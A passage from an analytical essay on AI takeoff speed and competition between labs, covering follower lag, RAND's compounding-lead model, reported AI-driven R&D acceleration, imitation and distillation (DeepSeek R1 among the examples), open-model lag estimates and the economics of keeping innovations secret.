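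Real growth would level off before reaching the limit, and the follower would arrive at the same plateau three months later. The leader wins only if it uses those three months to stop the follower or to secure something the follower can't take back. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the leader taking such action, as well as on steep growth.

It also matters whether a follower gets going at all before the leader has finished. Suppose that followers' delays average four months, roughly the recent lag of the best open-weight models, and vary exponentially, so that short delays are common and long ones rare. The chance that a given follower starts before a takeoff of *T* months is over is:

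*P* = 1 − e^(−*T*/4)

| Length of takeoff | Chance that the follower starts in time |
|---|---|
| 18 months | 99% |
| 6 months | 78% |
| 3 months | 53% |
| 1 month | 22% |
| 1 week | 6% |

With three followers instead of one, the chance that at least one starts within a one-month takeoff rises from 22 to 53 percent, if their delays are independent. They may well not be, since one missing idea could delay all three. A follower could also start before the takeoff ends but too late to be much of a rival, for example in the seventeenth month of an 18-month takeoff.

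These figures assume that delays don't shrink as the takeoff gets faster. The chance depends only on the ratio of the takeoff's length to the average delay. If a takeoff takes one month instead of 18 and delays also become 18 times shorter, the chance is still 99 percent. If the average delay falls only from four months to one for the same one-month takeoff, the chance is 63 percent.

Yudkowsky is right about extremely fast takeoffs. People need some minimum time to notice an advance and ship chips, so a fast enough takeoff will be over before any follower can begin. If MTAIR's diagram measures the ease of catching up by the number of months a follower needs, it should have an arrow from speed to distribution, because predicting who wins also requires knowing the takeoff speed. The arrow is unnecessary if the measure is the follower's delay relative to the leader's progress, which already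 accounts for speed.

### RAND's model of compounding leads

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, studies leads between two economies instead of two companies. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself, so that the income gap keeps widening and the follower can't feasibly restore the balance in time. It doesn't imply that the leader could coerce anyone.

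Sytsma tracks several gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap Δ*x* measures the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap Δ*z* in how widely each economy uses it, and the hardware gap Δ*h* in computing capacity. When investment is slow to respond, a gap in other capital matters too. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means parity and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much.

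The leader begins with a temporary head start. Once this has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, two equations determine what happens:

dΔ*x*/d*t* = λ*ₓ*Δ*x* + βΔ*z*

dΔ*z*/d*t* = ρΔ*x* + λ*_z*Δ*z*

The two λs are the rates at which each gap grows or shrinks on its own. They are negative if the follower catches up through imitation and the spread of knowledge. At −0.14, for example, a gap halves in five years. Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion as a positive λ*ₓ*, which means that better AI directly speeds up the leader's further progress. β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ is how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

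The gaps close if λ*ₓ* + λ*_z* < 0 and λ*ₓ*λ*_z* > βρ. Suppose both λs are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead shrinks. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, with each gap eventually doubling about every seven years. Because the gaps are logarithms, a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one doubling and sixteenfold after two. This can happen even if neither economy's AI improves itself, as long as learning from deployment widens the gaps faster than the follower can narrow them.

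If hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy AI much more widely than its chips allow. That holds it back at first, but it also has more income, and it can spend this on more chips:

dΔ*h*/d*t* = μΔ*y* + λ*ₕ*Δ*h*

Here Δ*y* is the income gap and μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. A shortage that was slowing the leader can then become one that only the leader can afford to overcome. The speed of investment and the supply of hardware together give four cases.

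| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment responds quickly** | The lead compounds if technology and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough | The lead compounds if income buys hardware, and hardware improves AI, faster than the follower catches up |
| **Investment responds slowly** | The same condition applies, but the income gap takes longer to appear | The lead can compound through delayed effects of income on hardware, deployment and technology |

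The stability condition also shows when speed matters. If all four rates in the first pair of equations become ten times larger, both λ*ₓ*λ*_z* and βρ rise a hundredfold, and a lead that was fading still fades, only faster. But if only β rises tenfold in the stable example above, from 0.1 to 1, then βρ becomes 0.1, which is more than 0.04, and the lead compounds. The first case corresponds to leaks that keep pace with research, and the second to leaks that don't.

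### How often do leads compound in the simulations?

Sytsma drew 4,000 random sets of parameters, gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months, and simulated each pair of economies for 20 years. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. That share varied from 39 to 62 percent depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In about a fifth of the runs, the economies converged. In the rest, the lead compounded so slowly that the leader was on average only 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years.

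Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and mutual reinforcement between technology and deployment drove the remaining two. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one.

These frequencies mostly reflect the ranges that Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew λ*ₓ* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the draws contained an intelligence explosion from the start. About 78 percent of those should have reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 percent of the rest. Leads can therefore compound without an explosion, but even in this model they rarely become extreme within 20 years.

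The upper limit of 0.50 is a guess. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. This implies that the logarithmic gap widens by about 0.5 a year. Using 0.5 as λ*ₓ* instead makes the gap widen in proportion to its size, which is a much stronger assumption once the leader is more than about 2.7 times ahead.

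β and ρ both range from 0 to 1, and Sytsma says plainly that no data exist for either. Their product averages 0.25, while the product of the λs can't exceed 0.11 when both are negative. If hardware is plentiful, most draws therefore favour the leader even without an explosion. In practice, growing deployment usually runs into a hardware limit, which is why reinvestment accounts for nearly all the extreme cases of this kind.

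The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, that each economy makes a single good, and that the rates never change. It leaves out allies, third countries and any loss of control over AI. The assumption of constant rates probably matters most because, as Sytsma notes, if catching up became easier as the gap grew, a lead that widens without limit in the model could settle at a large but finite size. Perfect substitution seems less important, since an appendix shows that a lead can still compound if people remain partly necessary.

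How a lead grows affects whether the follower can limit it. Sytsma tested a package of measures that slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, starting when the leader was five times richer than the follower. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one.

### Is progress speeding up evenly?

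By late 2026, AI laboratories had begun to publish evidence about whether AI was speeding up their research. The most detailed assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which METR spent about eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

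METR also estimated that the overall pace had about doubled, but gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic would have improved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

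METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once in 2026 and then returned to its old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

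Acceleration is uneven within a laboratory. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, and a gain for individuals needn't be a gain for the company. Still, the estimate is compatible with the company working only about twice as fast. That would happen if AI made 55 percent of the necessary work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged.

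OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows similar unevenness between tasks. In October, agents working alone succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them. Their success rate on work that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's data that the length of real research tasks agents can do reliably grew far more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. Naam finds a similar pattern in Google's internal data, where real work was also far messier than benchmark tasks. These findings are a good reason to doubt forecasts based on benchmarks, but they don't show that research as a whole failed to speed up, since people now do the remaining work alongside many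 agents.

OpenAI has also published its models' pretraining loss, which is their prediction error before the later stages of training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for the latest models. The company's chart shows improvement accelerating steeply in 2026.

The acceleration looks steep partly because the loss had barely changed before. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored much like GPT-4, which was almost three years older, because OpenAI's progress in between came mainly from later stages of training. OpenAI attributes the recent fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models.

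The same data allow an unusually direct comparison of Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's evaluation set and scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meanwhile improved to about 0.76, the level at which its models began to produce major results in mathematics. This gives OpenAI a capability lead of about 0.06. If Microsoft can match OpenAI's 2026 pace, it will reach 0.76 much sooner than it would have at the earlier pace, as in Kokotajlo's correction.

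Earlier accelerations seem to have reached much of the field. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI scores rose 90 percent faster from April 2024, as several developers were turning to reasoning models. But Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools.

An acceleration by only one developer would change the race much more. If two laboratories were level in October 2025 and one then doubled its pace while the other did not, the faster one would be a year ahead twelve months later. Public scores from late May 2026 showed no such gap between Google and Anthropic, which were less than a point apart on the ECI. But METR's estimate rests partly on models that finished training between July and October, and public scores don't cover any models Google had not released.

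## Imitation and catching up

A leader gains more from faster progress when its rivals take longer to copy its advances. Copying is cheaper than discovery, but a rival still has to work out the details and pay for its own training run.

### Why it costs less to follow

The leader pays for failed ideas as well as successful ones. Suppose each new training method costs $100 million to develop and has a one-in-five chance of success. The leader then spends an average of $500 million for each method that works. A follower that waits for the result can spend $100 million on a method it knows works. The follower probably also needs fewer attempts to get the details right. If one of ten designs is right, a leader that tries them in random order will test 5.5 on average, while a follower that has narrowed the choice to two will test 1.5.

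Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that the effort is worth making, and compares this to the breaking of the four-minute mile. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The team knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or training methods. Its version scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, and used roughly half the compute.

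Waiting also makes computing cheaper, but a few months don't save much. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues assumed, over four months the price of a given computation falls by about 10 percent, and better algorithms reduce the amount of computation needed by about 30 percent.

Followers still have to do research. Epoch AI finds that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would be unnecessary if they were copying finished recipes. Leaders also learn from followers by reading their papers and hiring their staff. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

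### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning and most details of the training. But it disclosed that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and that results improved with more of this training and more time to think. Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly which methods to try.

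DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. DeepSeek started from V3, a general language model that it had released in December, and gave it problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could check. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and each answer *i* earned a reward *rᵢ*. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to how it compared with the rest of its group:

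*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, each right answer gets an *A* of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning, because the model finds it through trial and error. DeepSeek added rounds of training on selected examples, partly to make the reasoning readable.

DeepSeek had published this algorithm, called GRPO, in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. R1 was therefore only partly an imitation. DeepSeek already had a suitable method and a strong base model, and o1 showed that it was worth using them together on a large scale.

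Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. V3, the base model DeepSeek already had, accounts for about 3.3 × 10²⁴ of R1's total, so the reasoning training added perhaps a fifth to the compute used for V3. A newcomer without such a base model would have needed enough compute for both.

How long the reproduction took depends on what counts as a match. *How far behind are open models?* puts the delay at 4.3 months, because R1 passed several benchmark scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that the original R1 was still 12 points behind on a composite of harder tests. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. DeepSeek may not have been the quickest follower, as Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic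 had reasoning models working within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

### How far behind followers are

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, because the developers closest behind the leaders tend to publish their weights. Epoch AI uses its general index, the ECI, and a version of it for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the cybersecurity version to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Two government bodies also run their own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, which advocates for open models, made an estimate from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

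| Source | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models on the ECI, 2023–2025 | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models on the ECI, January–May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models on the ECI since 2023 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity | 4–7 |
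| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's September 2026 report | Length of task completed | 4.4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The rise from three to four months in Epoch AI's figures is weak evidence of a trend. The earlier estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and the average capability gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The estimate also covers periods with very different lags. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while in mid-2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model.

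The four-month figure rests on a lenient test of whether open models have caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model overall had not been significantly better. Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled test scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of these versions. If the open model must have the higher score in the index itself, the lag grows to six months. The average gap of 8 points suggests a similar lag, since a frontier that gains 14 points a year takes almost seven months to gain 8.

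*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. It measures both gaps the same way, from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open model does. The longer gap on private benchmarks suggests that open-model developers train more heavily for tests they can see. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, which can subtly degrade them, and because OpenAI has access to most of the problems in one of the private benchmarks.

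This method can also produce longer lags than Epoch AI's because a single release may close several gaps of different ages. One score that Kimi K2.5 passed had stood for about ten months, although the model as a whole was less than ten months behind.

In cybersecurity, the lag behind closed models depends on the task. AISI gave models 70 short problems, with five attempts at each, and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. The four-month lag is clearly shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025, but the lag of almost seven months is within that range.

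In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which rivalled the best US models on key benchmarks ten weeks later, but those benchmarks didn't test cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the US leaders when the UK and US institutes tested it on developing exploits, though the US institute, CAISI, based its estimate on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

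GLM-5.3 came closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it about five months earlier. Barry's estimate of six to seven months suggests that the lower end of Amodei's range was about right.

### What unreleased models hide

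All these measurements start the clock when a model comes out, but developers can use a model before they release it. The true lag is therefore:

lag between releases + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview in mid-February 2026, about 114 days passed before the public could use its close relative, Claude Fable 5. Z.ai probably releases its models within days of finishing training, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. If a follower releases a comparable model four months after the leader, but the leader waited 114 days to release its model and the follower waited only a week, the follower finished training about seven and a half months after the leader.

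Lambert thinks this difference in release speed is probably the biggest reason Chinese laboratories appear to keep up. While American companies spend months testing a finished model, their Chinese competitors can keep improving theirs.

The size of the lag also depends on whether it is measured backwards or forwards. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's present level, which nobody can measure until the follower gets there. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated both for Kimi K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Looking back, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, based on a preliminary ECI score. Looking forward, Moonshot and Z.ai would need until late December 2026 to match Mythos Preview, almost nine months after Anthropic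 announced it.

That forecast depends on a converted score for Mythos Preview and on trends fitted to individual companies. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months. The choice of test matters just as much. On an index weighted towards agents and short coding tasks, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind.

### Learning from the leader's outputs

A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer has a stronger "teacher" model answer many questions and trains its own "student" model on the answers. In the original version, the student learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word *w*, by minimising:

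−Σ *p*(teacher, *w*) · log *p*(student, *w*)

If the teacher model assigns a probability of 60 percent to "rain" as the next word and 30 percent to "snow", the student model learns both figures. A competitor that pays for access usually sees only the word "rain", so it needs more examples to learn the same probabilities.

DeepSeek showed how well distillation works by using R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. It used about 800,000 examples, or around 4 billion tokens, which is tiny for language-model training. Epoch AI gives the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

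| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the 7-billion-parameter student scored nearly as well as R1 on MATH, but the smallest student did little better on GPQA than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Distillation seems to transfer a narrow skill much more easily than broad knowledge.

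Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax alone could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used for its student models. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July 2026. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official called distillation Washington's main explanation for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several.

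Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. Epoch AI scores them at 148.2 and 150.0 on the ECI, a difference well within the uncertainty of either score, though it calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, the delay would account for a factor of about 1.6 in compute, leaving a factor of roughly seven to explain.

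Epoch AI guesses that distillation can produce several-fold savings, but not tenfold. If it saved Moonshot a factor of three or four, the remaining factor of about two could come from copied methods, good engineering or an error in the estimate for GPT-5. Distillation could therefore be the largest single contributor without explaining most of the difference, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how much distillation it used.

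Lambert thinks distillation isn't the major factor. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed the improvement entirely to more training after the initial stage, with more compute and a larger, more varied set of tasks. A developer can't get the software for running such training at scale from a competitor's answers, but it can buy some of the training tasks. Lambert reports that American data companies have been selling them to Chinese laboratories. He also credits Z.ai's skill and its narrower focus on the most valuable uses.

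A follower that depends on distillation should do worst at tasks the leader's models refuse, so those tasks offer a partial test of whether followers rely on it. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. But GLM-5.3 did much better at exploits within weeks, although the leaders still restricted that capability. The evidence therefore points more to differences between followers than to one explanation for all of them. scaling01 thinks some of the Chinese gains must come from distillation, but notes that the fastest-improving laboratories may also have trained for the most visible tests or been lucky.

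### When the frontier speeds up

If the frontier moves twice as fast and followers stay the same number of months behind, an 8-point gap on the ECI becomes 16 points. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete. At that ratio, followers' models would go from completing tasks a third as long as the leader's to tasks about a ninth as long. To keep the gap at 8 points, followers would have to halve their delay.

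Cyber capabilities show that followers' lag can shrink when measured in months without clearly shrinking when measured in capability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. If the pace really changed between the two estimates, the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months was worth 0.75 to 1.25 doublings and the 2026 lag of 4 to 7 months was worth 0.85 to 1.5, so followers would have fallen slightly further behind in capability.

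But the new estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, so the pace may have been that fast throughout. If so, the 2025 lag equaled 1.3 to 2.1 doublings, and followers have since narrowed the gap.

Broader measurements disagree as well. Progress at the ECI frontier sped up from 6 to 14 points a year in September 2024, and Epoch AI's average lag hardly changed, though its first estimate is too uncertain to rule out a large change. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap has grown since R1 came out in January 2025. Cloutier and colleagues find that followers take about half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before: 8.5 months for reasoning models, then 4.8 and 6 months to match the first strong agents. They compare only three eras and chose different benchmarks for each.

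Mozilla's figures are the most favourable to followers. They show the length of tasks that open models can complete doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. On scaling01's ECI trends, they would never catch up.

Whether followers can keep up with a faster leader depends on which parts of imitation AI can speed up.

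| Step | How much AI can help | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what the leader did | A lot | Getting a first clue from a release, a paper or a leak |
| Writing code and training tasks | A lot | Checking that the tasks teach the right thing |
| Collecting the leader's outputs | A lot | Getting access to the model |
| Testing different versions | Partly | Chips to run the experiments |
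| The main training run | Only through more efficient methods | Chips, and perhaps three months |
| Hiring people who know the method | Very little | People's decisions, contracts and moves |

Suppose a follower needs one month to work out a new method and three months to train a model with it. If AI makes the first step ten times faster, the total falls only from 4 months to 3.1. If the frontier also moves twice as fast, an 8-point gap would still grow to about 12 points.

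A follower can avoid some of the wait by improving a model it already has. Z.ai was able to announce GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about two months after releasing GLM-5.2, because it didn't train a new base model. A follower can also shorten a training run by spreading it over more chips, but chip controls make those harder for Chinese companies to get.

AI will probably help the leader more than its followers. Epoch AI expects developers with more compute to run more and better AI researchers. For now, followers can reduce this disadvantage by paying to use the leader's models. A Chinese laboratory can use an American model to write its code, and it may also have a good model of its own. According to scaling01, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was at the frontier in writing the low-level programs that make AI experiments run faster.

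A follower can't copy something it has never heard of, however much AI it has. DeepSeek could start trying to match o1 in September 2024 because OpenAI had announced the model and outlined how it worked. If OpenAI had used o1 only for its own research, DeepSeek would have had to make the discovery itself or wait for a leak.

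## Secrecy

How soon followers learn of an innovation depends first on what its discoverer does with it. A project can publish the innovation, license it, sell products made with it, or tell nobody. A project benefits from secrecy when it gains more from being the only one with the innovation than it could from sharing it.

### Keep or sell

Yudkowsky gives the example of the novelist Stephen King, who sells each book to hundreds of thousands of readers and buys other books with the proceeds. King would gain almost nothing by keeping the only copy. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an AI that finds a trick that will lead to superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology in five seconds, a case he considers too extreme to be plausible. Even if a rival would pay a billion dollars for the trick within one second, the AI would do better to keep it secret for the five seconds it needs to take over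 the universe.

Real innovations fall somewhere in between. A project that sells an idea can still use it, so all it gives up is being the only user. Suppose the project is worth *V*, and this value rises and falls with its capability relative to its rivals'. Capability normally doubles every *D* months. The innovation makes progress faster by a fraction *g* and would stay secret for *L* months. If the project keeps it, then by the time the secret is out it will have gained on its rivals by a factor of:

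*u* = 2^(*gL*/*D*)

Keeping the innovation is therefore worth *V*(*u* − 1). Each of *n* equally valuable rivals would lose ground by the same factor and end up worth *V*/*u*, so it would pay up to *V*(1 − 1/*u*) to have the innovation too. The project should keep it if:

*V*(*u* − 1) > *nV*(1 − 1/*u*)

This simplifies to *u* > *n*. For example, take three rivals, a value of $100 billion for each project, and an innovation that makes progress 50 percent faster and would stay secret for six months.

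| Doubling time | *u* | Value of keeping | Most that three rivals would pay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.09 | $9 billion | $25 billion | Sell |
| 6 months | 1.41 | $41 billion | $88 billion | Sell |
| 2 months | 2.83 | $183 billion | $194 billion | Sell, just |
| 1 month | 8 | $700 billion | $263 billion | Keep |

Faster growth raises both amounts. A rival can't pay more than it has, but the leader's possible gain has no limit in this model.

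This result assumes that the secret still lasts six months. If secrets come out proportionally sooner as progress speeds up, *L*/*D* stays the same and speed doesn't affect the choice. The choice also depends on the number of buyers. With nine rivals, selling would be the better option even in the last row, and customers who don't compete with the seller would add revenue without reducing its lead.

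*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives racing as a separate cause of secrecy. A project in a race may fear that a rival with the innovation will win outright, which makes every sale to a rival more costly. In the two-month row, selling is worth only $11 billion more than keeping the innovation. If selling to each rival cost another $4 billion, keeping it would be the better choice, even with no change in speed.

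Danger is a third reason for secrecy, which Martin and Eth leave out. Yudkowsky gives two examples of people keeping discoveries to themselves. Hedge funds hide their trading methods, which presumably earn less once others use them. The physicist Leo Szilard didn't immediately tell the world about fission chain reactions because they could lead to a bomb in the wrong hands. Szilard's reason would have applied at any speed of progress.

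A different model gives some reason to doubt that fast growth makes projects shift effort from earning money to improving their own software. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, considers an AI that can either earn money to buy hardware or improve its own software. If its intelligence depends on *S*^α · *H*^β, where *S* is software and *H* is hardware, it does best by spending α/(α + β) of its effort on software. This is half if the two matter equally, and two thirds if software matters twice as much. The best share stays the same if the AI's earnings grow exponentially with the economy, or if hardware gets steadily cheaper. However, Hoffman assumes that the AI keeps its software to itself, so the model leaves open whether a project would sell its software if it could.

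AI companies can also sell a model's answers while keeping secret the method that produced the model, an option the inequality leaves out. This brings in much of the revenue and gives away much less of the lead, although rivals can still learn from the answers through distillation. Faster progress might therefore lead companies to stop publishing their methods long before they stop selling access.

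### What favours openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) is an early analysis of why AI companies publish their research. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, sometimes with the code. Bostrom thought hiring was an important reason. Publications show future employers what a researcher can do. This matters most to talented young researchers who have yet to build a reputation, so a company that forbids publishing has trouble recruiting them. Publishing also brings prestige and lets managers compare their teams' work with outside standards.

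A company may profit even from an idea that everyone can use. Copying takes time, so the company has the idea to itself for a while. It may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. In Bostrom's example, a mining company invents a way to reach difficult ore and gains from its own deposits even if all its competitors copy the technique.

AI may weaken some of the incentives to publish research. Once AI systems do most of a company's research, the company has less need to attract people who want to publish. A head start from a new discovery also becomes more valuable if a few weeks of exclusive use bring a large gain in capability.

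The need for money gives AI projects a reason to release products. In 2019, Kokotajlo doubted that it would force a leading project to do so, because investors, a parent company or a government could fund the project for about five years. DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing roughly a billion dollars a year. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" about their innovations early in the takeoff.

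The leading AI companies have since become far more dependent on customers. Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. A company that stopped selling would have to replace a large source of funds. Kokotajlo may still be right about methods, since a company can stop disclosing its research while it advertises its products.

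Investors and the law require AI developers to disclose some information, but mostly not their training methods. Anthropic had to reveal its revenue and computing costs before it could sell shares to the public. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A competitor could not learn from these disclosures how to train a better model. In 2017, Bostrom similarly distinguished openness about science and code from openness about capabilities, safety techniques, goals and plans.

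Bostrom also saw that a project could benefit from publishing its early work and become secretive later. Ideas published long before advanced AI would probably have spread by the time they mattered, even if the project had kept them secret. But because a project can stop publishing, its early openness does not credibly commit it to sharing advanced AI.

Secrecy also tends to favour large projects, according to Bostrom. Suppose one project is twice the size of its only rival and has a two-thirds chance of being first to each new idea. If all ideas are public and whoever adds the last one wins, the larger project wins 67 percent of the time. If neither shares anything and each must find ten ideas for itself, the larger project wins 94 percent of the time. Its advantage grows because luck averages out over ten discoveries and the smaller project can no longer build on the larger one's work.

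### How secrets get out

A project will not keep an idea to itself forever, even if it tells nobody. AI speeds up some of the ways secrets get out much more than others.

| Route | What gets out | Does AI make it faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff moves | Methods, including what failed | Hardly |
| Spies on the staff | Plans, methods and code | Hardly |
| Intrusion into computers | Code, documents and trained weights | Probably, though AI also helps defenders |
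| Inference from products | Proof that something works, and hints about how | Yes, once the product is out |
| Independent rediscovery | The idea itself | Yes, as fast as rivals' research |

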